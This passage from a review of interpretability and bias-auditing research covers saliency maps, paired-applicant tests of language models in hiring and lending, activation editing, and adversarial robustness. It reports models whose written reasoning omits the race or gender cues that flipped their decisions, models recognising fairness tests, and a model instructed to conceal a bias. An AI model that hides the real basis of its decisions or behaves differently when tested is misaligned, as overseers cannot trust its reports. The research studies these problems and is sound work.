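| Biased model's map of an image with the signal, against a map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 | High |
| Biased and clean models' maps of images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 | Low |
| Biased and clean models' maps of images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 | Low |

In the first row, the user already suspects the signal and looks at images that contain it. The maps then mark the tag fairly well but miss the blur, which has no edges or shape for them to pick out.

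The second row describes a user who suspects nothing and looks at ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning in this situation, though their figures are a little less clear-cut. Only guided backpropagation produced closely matching maps for the biased and clean models, scoring 0.75. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their maps of the two models did look different. But an auditor normally has only one model and can't make this comparison, and an odd-looking map of the wrist bones doesn't reveal a tag that isn't in the X-ray.

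The third row concerns false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues showed the clean models X-rays with a tag, the maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against a map that marked only the tag, although these models ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag in biased models but also raised the most false alarms.

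Concept activation revealed the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and it rarely raised false alarms. It had trouble detecting the blur even when the user tested for it. If the user tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for the biased and clean models were statistically indistinguishable. Training-point ranking worked for all three signals, but only if the user examined an image that contained the signal.

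Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. They answered from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had not been warned about spurious signals, the median rating of the biased model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. Adebayo and colleagues treat this as a failure because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. That seems fair, though the explanations did make people more cautious. People shown training-point ranking were as cautious about the clean model, which also got a 3. Among people who knew what signals to expect, only those shown concept activation rejected the biased model, with a median rating of 2.

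### A classifier in place of the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reported a much more favorable result. They replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 clean models to recognize simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell whether a model was biased, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where guessing would be right half the time.

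On one set of images, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with saliency maps, depending on the signal. On the other set, it was right at least 98% of the time. This held even for images that didn't contain the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would help a person.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different premises of the bias claim. Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanation contains any trace of the bad reason, and Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a reader can see that trace. The classifier also had an advantage that no auditor has. It was trained on 140 correctly labeled models, and the biased ones all relied on the same signal it later had to detect. A bank checking its only credit model has no such collection, and if it could train 70 models that it knew were free of bias,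 it could use one of those instead.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the similarity scores. In a simple test case, ideal saliency maps scored 1.000 on the measure for known signals, and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. This is a reason for some caution about the hand X-ray figures, but the ratings from the 200 participants don't depend on the similarity scores.

### Inputs that matter for an innocent reason

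Later tests on images support the finding about known signals. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a small patch in training photographs of dogs, then added it to photographs of ships and applied their attribution method to the ship photographs. The more common the patch had been in training, the more of the attribution fell on it. But the researchers knew about the patch and chose the photographs accordingly.

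Recent work has found another source of false alarms. A model may use an input that is unrelated to the outcome, called a suppressor, because it helps to correct another input. Suppose employers in district 1 pay everyone an allowance of £3,000 to cover higher rents. The allowance raises the income that the bank records but not the borrower's ability to repay. An accurate model would subtract £3,000 from the recorded income of anyone in district 1. District would then get a negative attribution, which an auditor might mistake for discrimination, although residents of district 1 repay as often as everyone else and the model treats them correctly.

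The explanation is faithful here, because the model does use the district. The auditor's mistake is to assume that the model uses it as a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments with planted watermarks and concludes that feature attributions alone cannot separate the two cases. It also found that attributions depended more on how conspicuous a watermark was than on how much it revealed about the right answer. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) corrected methods such as LIME and SHAP to give suppressors less credit, and the correction outperformed other methods on a benchmark of artificial images. It might spare an auditor some false alarms, but it does so by showing less of what the model computes.

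### Tests on tables

Most decision-support models work on tables, for which there is much less evidence. Biases should in some ways be easier to find in a table than in an image. A table has perhaps 20 named columns, so a model can't rely on a column that is invisible, as a blur in an image can be. But a named column can still be a proxy that people don't recognize.

Ruggeri, Dethise and Canini (2023), in *On Detecting Biased Predictions with Post-hoc Explanation Methods*, came close to a planted-bias test. They used a well-known dataset for predicting whether an American earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners in it is about 20 percentage points lower among women than among men. They trained neural networks on nine versions of the data. Some versions left out sex, and some left out or simplified family relationship, which can reveal sex through the values "husband" and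 "wife". One version balanced the outcomes between the sexes. They counted a prediction as biased if it flipped when they changed the person's sex, also changing "husband" or "wife" where relevant. They then used LIME, SHAP and anchors to look for the biased predictions.

The explanations, together with ordinary statistics, helped show that a model was biased and where the bias came from. But the explanations often failed to identify which individuals had received biased predictions, and the three methods did not always agree.

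Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, simulated loan applications from two groups. They multiplied one group's qualification scores by up to 1.6 and the other's by as little as 0.4, and varied the groups' shares of the population, which gave 16 scenarios. The bias was not visible in overall accuracy, but they exposed it with an outcome audit, comparing accuracy and approval rates by group. These simulations would be an excellent test bed for interpretability, but the study used Shapley values only afterwards, to examine how different repairs changed the model. It did not test whether the values would have revealed the bias to someone who didn't know about it.

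*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared LIME, a version of SHAP and a simpler method on tables without any planted bias. LIME had low faithfulness, and SHAP's explanations were the least stable of the three. These results justify caution about both methods, but they don't show how often either one detects bias. A study could easily combine the two designs by giving people SHAP's output for the simulated loan models without telling them which ones are biased.

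### Hate-speech filters

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough test in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, using models that decide whether an online comment is hateful. They measured the bias the models already had, rather than planting one. To do this, they replaced the words for one group in a comment with the words for another, for example "black" with "white", and recorded how far the predicted probability moved. This gives a ground truth for each comment. They then tested 16 variants of feature attribution, with the words of the comment as inputs.

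The researchers first tested whether explanations can be used to detect biased predictions. If they can, words that name a group should get large attributions in comments where swapping those words changes the output a lot. The best methods did reasonably well. For racial bias in BERT, an older language model, the correlation was 0.62 for occlusion, which removes a word and records how the output changes, and 0.66 when the researchers ignored the direction of the change. For Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, the best correlation was only 0.32. The version of SHAP they tested had a correlation of 0.21 on BERT and 0.02 on Qwen3-4B.

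Occlusion succeeds partly because it resembles the measure used to judge it. Both rerun the model after changing a word, which occlusion deletes and the measure replaces, so their results should agree. Standard measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would work. They cover every word in a comment, while the test for bias concerns only the few words that name a group.

The explanations still did better than language models acting as judges. When asked whether predictions relied on bias or stereotypes, Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of 4,000, and those were less biased on average than the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better than Qwen3-4B but worse than a simple rule based on attributions. Today's best models are far more capable than either, so this comparison may be out of date.

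The second test was whether explanations can be used to pick the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues ranked differently trained versions of each model by how much attribution the explanations gave to group words in a sample of 200 or 500 comments. No explanation method consistently matched swapping the group words in the same sample and measuring the bias directly, which also often took less computation. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased can change how its attributions behave, making them hard to compare between models.

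In the third test, Wang and colleagues used explanations in training. They penalized large attributions to group words, so the model learned to rely on those words less. This often reduced bias with little loss of accuracy, but not on every measure. In one experiment with BERT and integrated gradients, the racial gap in the share of hateful comments that the model missed fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. When they tuned the same method to reduce the racial gap in accuracy, that gap grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points. Occlusion and several other methods could still flag biased predictions in models trained with such penalties.

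Training of this kind requires someone to specify in advance which inputs the model should ignore. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that the best methods for training models not to use shortcuts depend on labels for these inputs. The list need not be complete, though. Wang and colleagues got nearly the same results for gender with five pronouns as with 222 words for each gender.

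In a small audit, six annotators looked at 48 comments with explanations from different methods and rated how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with the measured bias at 0.43 for the best method, the version of occlusion that ignores direction, and at 0.25 for SHAP. The correlation was only 0.12 for the explanations that annotators found easiest to interpret. These figures are rough because there were so few comments. The annotators also knew that they were looking for racial bias, and they gave no bias ratings without an explanation, so the audit doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

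### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a bias

Whether explanations work in these tests depends largely on whether the user already suspects a particular bias. A user who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can look at X-rays with tags and check whether the map marks them. Without that suspicion, the user would have to notice the tag without knowing that it matters. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations can often confirm a suspected signal if it is visible, with some false alarms, but they found no method that reliably revealed an unsuspected one.

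Explanations are also easiest to replace when an auditor is confirming a suspected bias. Adebayo and colleagues identified the biased models by adding the signal and running the model again, and Wang and colleagues did so by swapping words. An auditor with access to the model can do the same. Explanations would be most valuable for discovery, since nobody can test for a bias they haven't thought of. They may still lead an auditor to suspect the right bias, as in the example of the patient's identification number. This seems more likely with a short table than with an X-ray, but the tests on tables don't measure how often it happens.

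All of this assumes that the model's owner is honest. UNSW BusinessThink's *Beyond black box AI* and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) both warn that an owner can make a biased model's explanations look unbiased.

Some researchers have tried to automate the discovery of biases. Adebayo and colleagues tested a method that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) proposes comparing attributions across a whole dataset for the model under test, a model trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict a sensitive trait. This can show which part of an image carries the shortcut, but the auditor must first name the trait.

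*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with a list of candidate cues. For each cue, it takes the cases where the cue suggests one label but the correct label is another, and checks whether the model predicts the suggested label more often than when the cue is absent. It then tests the remaining cues by comparing predictions with and without them. For a lender, the first step would be to check whether, among past borrowers who repaid, the model refuses more of those in district 1 than elsewhere, and to repeat this for every other candidate cue. That amounts to an outcome audit across many possible groups, and it needs no feature attribution. It can find a bias that nobody suspected, as long as the cue is on the list.

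## Paired-applicant tests on language models that score people

Some decision-support models are now language models, which read an application as text and can write out reasons before giving a decision. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a British survey in which 62% of companies used AI of some kind for hiring. In lending, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) notes that language models are not standard as stand-alone credit models and usually predict less well than established methods on tables of data.

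Anyone can read the model's written reasons as an explanation of its decision. The model normally writes them before its answer, so they may shape the decision, which a post hoc explanation cannot do. But they may also leave out something that affected the decision. To check for omissions, researchers need to know what affected the decision without relying on the reasons.

### How a paired test works

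In a paired test, the researcher makes two copies of an application that differ only in a signal of race, gender or another trait, and runs the model on both. The signal is often a name. The difference in approval rates across many pairs measures bias. Economists first used this design on human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

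Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, advanced only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Pairs with the same decision for both candidates cancel out, so the statistical test uses only the remaining pairs, and chance could not easily produce a split as uneven as 953 to 443. The name changed the decision in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. This share is larger than the gap because flips in opposite directions offset each other in the gap. The 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

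A paired test detects only reactions to the signal that the auditor changes. The invented loan score would pass a test that changed only the applicant's name, even though its use of the district puts group B at a disadvantage. To detect this, the auditor would have to think of changing the district.

### Realistic prompts

Earlier paired tests suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove most of a language model's bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this holds for prompts more like those an employer would use. They took more than 100 real résumés from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Every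 prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, and they averaged the results over the four.

With a simple prompt, the four open models showed gaps of less than about 2 points. Karvonen and Marks then added details such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only roughly the top 10% of candidates. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points, and the largest gap in the study was 12 points. The three commercial models developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no directly.

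Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but removing it made little difference. When no names were given, open models still favoured candidates in an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over otherwise identical candidates from Georgetown or Emory.

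### What the written reasons left out

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for any mention of race or gender, both with keywords and by having GPT-4o review it. They found none, even in settings with a clear gap between groups. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in its trained reasoning mode, in a setting where it recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but race and gender never appeared as factors in the reasoning for those decisions.

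In one example, "Tamika Williams" and "Todd Baker" had the same résumé, with about 20 years of IT experience, an engineering degree and a military background. The model's reasoning for each applicant listed these strengths and raised concerns about the military experience and the résumé's format. The model recommended an interview for Williams, on the grounds that her skills would transfer, but rejected Baker over the same concerns. Either explanation looks reasonable by itself, and a recruiter would normally see only one.

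Some borderline decisions might also flip if one White man's name replaced another, so some of the 63 cases may not involve an unstated influence of race or gender. But random flips would not produce a 10-point gap in one direction, and nothing in the reasoning explained it.

A model's written reasoning is some evidence of whether its answers are biased. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave five small open models multiple-choice questions designed to elicit stereotypes. Biased reasoning and biased answers tended to occur together, but the correlation was below 0.6 for every model and type of bias. These figures depend on a larger language model's labelling of the reasoning as biased or unbiased. A stereotype in the reasoning is therefore some reason for concern, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the decision was unbiased.

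### Whether asking for reasons changes the decision

Asking for reasons might still help if it made the model decide more carefully. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, the racial gap disappeared when commercial models wrote brief reasoning before answering, but it returned when the prompt also required candidates to be in the top 10%.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés written for jobs in Singapore. Instead of names, the researchers added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. Models could identify ethnicity from the languages and gender from the other details. In one test, each model compared a résumé that contained the details with the same résumé without them. In the other, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group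 reached the top score for a job. They ran both tests with and without asking the model for a rationale of two or three sentences.

| Gap between the best and worst group, average of 18 models | No rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Share of head-to-head comparisons won | 6.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Share of jobs with a top score | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |

The gaps grew slightly on average, but some models became fairer and others less fair, and none of the tests for a consistent direction was statistically significant. These results give employers no reason to rely on rationales to reduce bias, though they don't prove that rationales make it worse. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, across five open models, step-by-step reasoning reduced gender stereotyping in some models and datasets but not in others.

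The models in the Singapore study generally favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men and ranked Malay and Indian candidates lower. This differs from what Karvonen and Marks found with American résumés, so an employer can't assume that a model will favour the same groups everywhere.

### Searching for biases that the model does not state

Most paired tests vary race and gender because researchers think of those traits first. Bone and colleagues also varied age, and found that the later stages of training, which turn a raw language model into an assistant, made models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. This shift, which an audit limited to race and gender would have missed, occurred in eight of the ten models.

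Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of traits. Their method looks for what they call unverbalized biases, which affect a model's decisions but rarely appear among its stated reasons. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes traits that might affect the decision. It does not see the tested model's answers.
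2. For each trait, it writes instructions for adding the trait to an application and for removing it. Another check discards traits whose edits would change something else as well.
3. The tested model decides on both versions of each application and writes its reasons. The sample starts small and grows, and traits that seem unlikely to matter drop out along the way.
4. The method reports a trait if the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of traits tested, and if the reasons cite it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

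They applied the method to seven models and three tasks: 1,336 hiring cases built from Karvonen and Marks's résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. In hiring, the reported effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations. These effects are smaller than the largest in Karvonen and Marks's study, perhaps because the models always wrote out their reasoning.

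The method also found traits that the earlier studies had not tested. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for it. In the loan task, three models favoured applicants with better English, and two favoured a more formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, a single sentence about religion changed its decision. Its reasoning discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as disqualifying in one case and as outweighed by the applicant's good credit in the other.

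Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect of this kind, whether or not it is unfair, so people still have to judge the fairness of the effects the method finds. A lender might defend giving some weight to how clearly an applicant writes, but would find it harder to defend a preference based on religion.

Models differed in how often they mentioned such factors. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. In its reasoning on university applications, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background as a contribution to diversity. On loan applications, it noted the background but called it irrelevant. The method counts such a denial as a mention, so it could fail to report a model that calls ethnicity irrelevant but still responds to it. A mention gives an auditor a lead, but the auditor still needs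 a paired test to learn whether the factor changed the decision.

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a Gemma model to favour or penalise certain traits and to keep this out of its reasoning. The method detected 85% of these biases. It can miss a bias if the language model in the first step never proposes the trait. Still, it finds biases that nobody had specifically suspected, without examining the model's internals. The explanation methods rarely found such biases in laboratory tests.

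### How the form of the test affects the result

The newest large audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found much less bias. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. But the prompts were minimal. Karvonen and Marks's models also looked nearly unbiased with simple prompts, so the audit can't show how the newer models would behave with a company description and a strict quota.

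Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a ranking of four candidates who were identical except for their names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal ranks don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. When the candidates' qualifications varied too, the models described the request as a fairness test only 2% of the time. An audit is therefore more informative when varied qualifications disguise its purpose.

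The results also depend on which answers the test permits. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine open models to choose between pairs of equally qualified candidates. When they forbade ties, the models selected minority candidates at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, which suggested severe discrimination. The disparity vanished when they allowed ties, which seven of the nine models then chose at least 94% of the time. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever candidate came first.

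Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so this problem doesn't explain their results. But their measure of top scores can make small differences look large, because when the best score is 90, a score of 89 counts the same as a score of 40. In Chen and Xiao's test, differences between ethnic groups averaged less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. A gap of that size would matter only if an employer shortlisted strictly by rank.

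### Removing race and gender from the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks used interpretability to reduce the bias they had found. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Traits such as race often correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, so that moving an activation along the direction makes the model treat the text as if it concerned a person of another race. They found and neutralised these directions as follows:

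1. They ran the model on synthetic decision prompts that differed in race, and averaged the activations at each layer for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u for race. They found one for gender in the same way.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
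4. When the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation v to that midpoint, at every layer and for every piece of text.

The last step replaces v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with equal variation, and the averages were (3, 1) for White names and (1, 1) for Black names. The direction is then (1, 0), and the midpoint is 2. An activation of (2.7, 4) becomes (2, 4). The first number no longer distinguishes the groups, and the second, which might represent experience, stays the same.

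After this edit, the gaps in the four open models were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5, even with the detailed prompts. The edit also reduced the bias linked to colleges, even though the directions came from separate prompts that signalled race in other ways. This is evidence that the models were responding to the race they inferred from the college and not just to its prestige, so the internal analysis helped explain the bias as well as reduce it.

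Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, to measure any loss of general ability. They also reported how often each model recommended an interview in the detailed setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
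| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

They attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to bias correction, but this can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. If two groups of equal size differ by 12 points, bringing one to the level of the other changes the overall rate by at most 6. The overall rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. An employer using the edited model would need to check whether it still selected the right candidates.

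Other attempts at internal editing had more modest results. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, reduced racial bias in a small Gemma model by 37% to 57%, but the edit could fail when they changed the prompt format. In lending, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that a similar method cut the average gap in loan terms between White and Black applicants by about a third.

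### A race signal in a model that treats applicants equally

Detecting bias from the activations alone would be even more useful to auditors, but Tripathy and Buckmann's study of mortgage decisions shows why this is difficult. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typically White or Black. By this paired test the model was unbiased, approving 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name.

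The activations nevertheless contained a difference between the two groups that grew through most of the layers. When Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to certain middle layers, almost all of the 32 approved applications with White names in their sample became refusals. Adding differences between names of the same race had much less effect. They conclude that testing outputs is not enough, because a model can pass such tests while retaining associations that could affect its decisions under other conditions.

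That is a reasonable warning, especially since Karvonen and Marks found that ordinary changes to a prompt can bring out a bias. But no real application amplifies the signal 40 times. An auditor who looked only at the activations might have concluded that the model was discriminating when its decisions were almost perfectly balanced. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often interpret, and found no feature that clearly stood for race. Karvonen and Marks tried to use such features to predict which models would become biased under realistic prompts, but the results were inconclusive.

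For now, people who edit a model's internals need paired tests to find out which trait needs attention and whether the edit has worked. They also need access to the model's activations. An employer who rents a commercial model usually lacks that access but can still run paired tests.

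## Are interpretable models harder to fool? Theory and laboratory tests

Some claim that readable models have fewer weaknesses and that explanations help developers find those weaknesses. Researchers have also tested whether training neural networks to give sensible-looking explanations makes them more robust, and whether explanations can be used to catch altered inputs. Each of these four claims could be true without the others.

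### What makes a simple score easy to fool

Suppose the loan applicant whose score is −0.14 reports both income and years of employment, and can exaggerate each by up to e standard deviations without the bank noticing. The score can then rise by up to 0.5e + 0.3e = 0.8e. Exaggerating both by 0.175 standard deviations is enough to reverse the refusal, even though anyone can read the whole formula.

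An attacker who can shift several inputs to any linear score by up to e each can raise the score by up to e times the sum of those inputs' absolute weights. The shift needed to change a decision therefore depends on how much weight the model gives to inputs the attacker can change and how far the applicant is from the threshold. If the bank checks income against payslips, the applicant can exaggerate only the years employed, and needs a shift of 0.47 instead of 0.175.

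The number of inputs matters too. If a score has 100 changeable inputs, each with a weight of only 0.05, an attacker can shift it by 5e, about six times as much as the loan score. Images have thousands of inputs, which helps explain why changes too small to see can fool an image classifier. A short scorecard's advantage comes from having few inputs, since a long linear formula is just as transparent in principle but much easier to manipulate.

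### Models built around readable concepts

In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) attacked interpretable and non-interpretable models under the same conditions. The models predicted how experts had rated film music on eight scales, such as fear, tenderness and tension. The interpretable one was a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a few concepts that people understand and then computes its answer from those alone. It predicted seven musical qualities, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and used a linear formula to compute the eight ratings from them.

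They compared this model with two black boxes. One predicted the emotions directly from the sound. The other had the same seven-unit bottleneck, but they hadn't trained the units to stand for anything. They included it because squeezing a recording into seven numbers might make a network harder to fool even if the numbers mean nothing. They also made a version of each black box with adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model to answer them correctly.

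The attack altered each recording's spectrogram slightly, in up to 1,000 small steps that each increased the model's error. Over ten training runs, both black boxes lost far more accuracy than the interpretable model. The interpretable model lost about as much accuracy as the adversarially trained versions of the black boxes, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. On unaltered music, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the black boxes and 0.67 and 0.66 for their adversarially trained versions.

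This supports the idea that interpretable models are more robust, but as Hoedt and colleagues point out, the evidence comes from one model and one task. The interpretable model also learned from musicians' ratings of the seven qualities, which the black boxes never saw, and this may explain part of its advantage. Only the model's last step is readable. The network that computes qualities such as melodiousness from a spectrogram is as opaque as any other, and an attack on the sound has to go through it.

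Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, argues that a bottleneck creates a new weakness because attackers can target the concepts the final formula relies on. They might, for example, try to make a curved beak register as a straight one. Sridhar's model recognised 15 bird species from 312 such concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1. On average, shifting the concept values by a distance of 0.46 was enough to change the answer. Sridhar reports that a new training penalty raised this minimum to over 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original.

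The minimum shift of 4,200 cannot be an ordinary distance. Two sets of 312 values between 0 and 1 are at most √312, or about 17.7, apart, and a model that recognises several species must change its answer somewhere within that range. The claim also combines results from two settings of the penalty. One setting produced the 4,200 but cut accuracy from 72.2% to 61.6%. The other kept accuracy at 70.2% but had a minimum shift of 14.3. Sridhar did not attack a black-box model for comparison, so the study does not show whether the bottleneck made the model easier to fool.

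### Penalising large gradients

Other researchers have tried to make neural networks both more readable and more robust by changing their input gradients. An input gradient lists how fast the model's output changes as each input changes. For the loan score, it is the weights 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 for every applicant, but in a neural network it differs from case to case. An input gradient displayed as an image is the simplest kind of saliency map.

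Many attacks use the same gradient to decide which inputs to change. If g is the gradient and δ lists the changes an attacker makes to the inputs x, the output f changes by approximately

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ g · δ

where g · δ means multiplying each change by the matching entry of the gradient and adding the results. If the changes have a total length of at most e, the largest effect they can have is e times the length of g. A model with a shorter gradient therefore gives an attacker less to work with.

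Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, built this idea into training. Their networks minimised

prediction error + λ × (length of the error's input gradient)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the error's gradient has length 2 for some image. An alteration of length 0.1 can then raise the error by about 0.2. If the penalty shortens the gradient to 0.5, the same alteration can raise the error by only about 0.05.

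This reasoning holds only for changes small enough that the slope stays roughly constant. A network's output can be flat near its training cases but steep slightly further away, where the penalty does not measure the slope.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on images of digits, house numbers and letters. The penalised networks performed well on adversarial examples made to fool other networks, and generally outperformed adversarially trained networks when the alterations were large. But Ross and Doshi-Velez write that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", in which the attacker uses the model's own gradient. On the house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training protected best against such attacks.

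When attacks on the penalised networks succeeded, the altered image often looked like the wrong class to people too. For example, an altered 0 that the network misclassified as another digit might really resemble that digit. This is reassuring in an image classifier, because the model's mistakes become ones that a person might make. It would reassure a lender less, because a dishonest applicant wants to report a false income that a loan officer would find plausible.

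Ross and Doshi-Velez also found the penalised networks' gradients easier to interpret, and suggested that interpretable models may be hard to fool. Their experiment can't settle this, because the penalty could have improved interpretability and robustness separately.

### Why robust networks have clearer saliency maps

Saliency maps of ordinary networks often look like noise, while those of robust networks tend to show recognisable parts of the image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a geometric explanation. They measure the robustness of a prediction by its distance to the decision boundary, which is the length of the smallest change to the inputs that alters the decision. They then define the alignment between a case and its saliency map as

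alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖

where x lists the inputs, g is the gradient and ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. In a linear model with no constant term and a threshold of 0, the score is x · g, and dividing its size by ‖g‖ gives the distance to the boundary. Alignment and distance are then the same number.

The loan applicant's inputs are 0.4, 0.2 and 1, and the weights have a length of √0.5, or about 0.71. If we treat district as a number that can take any value, alignment and distance are both 0.14/0.71, or about 0.20. If the bank raises its threshold from 0 to 0.1, the applicant is 0.24 short instead of 0.14, so the distance grows to 0.34. The alignment stays at 0.20 because neither the inputs nor the weights have changed.

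A neural network contains many constants that act like this threshold. Etmann and colleagues proved that the distance estimated from the slopes at the case can exceed the alignment by at most an amount that depends on those constants and on how the slopes differ between answers. Because this is only an upper limit, a case with high alignment may still be very close to the boundary.

They then trained networks with the gradient penalty at different strengths. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks with a higher median distance to the boundary also had a higher median alignment. On handwritten digits, alignment rose at first and then levelled off.

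Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. The black background of a digit has the value 0, so it adds nothing to x · g even if the map shows that the absence of a stroke there matters. Similarly, an average income has the value 0 after standardisation, so the model's weight on income adds nothing to x · g for an applicant who earns that amount. The loan score is readable, yet its alignment for this applicant is low because the applicant is close to the threshold. Alignment reasonably explains why photographs reappear in the saliency maps of robust networks, but it is a poor guide to whether a loan officer can understand a credit model.

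### Which causes which

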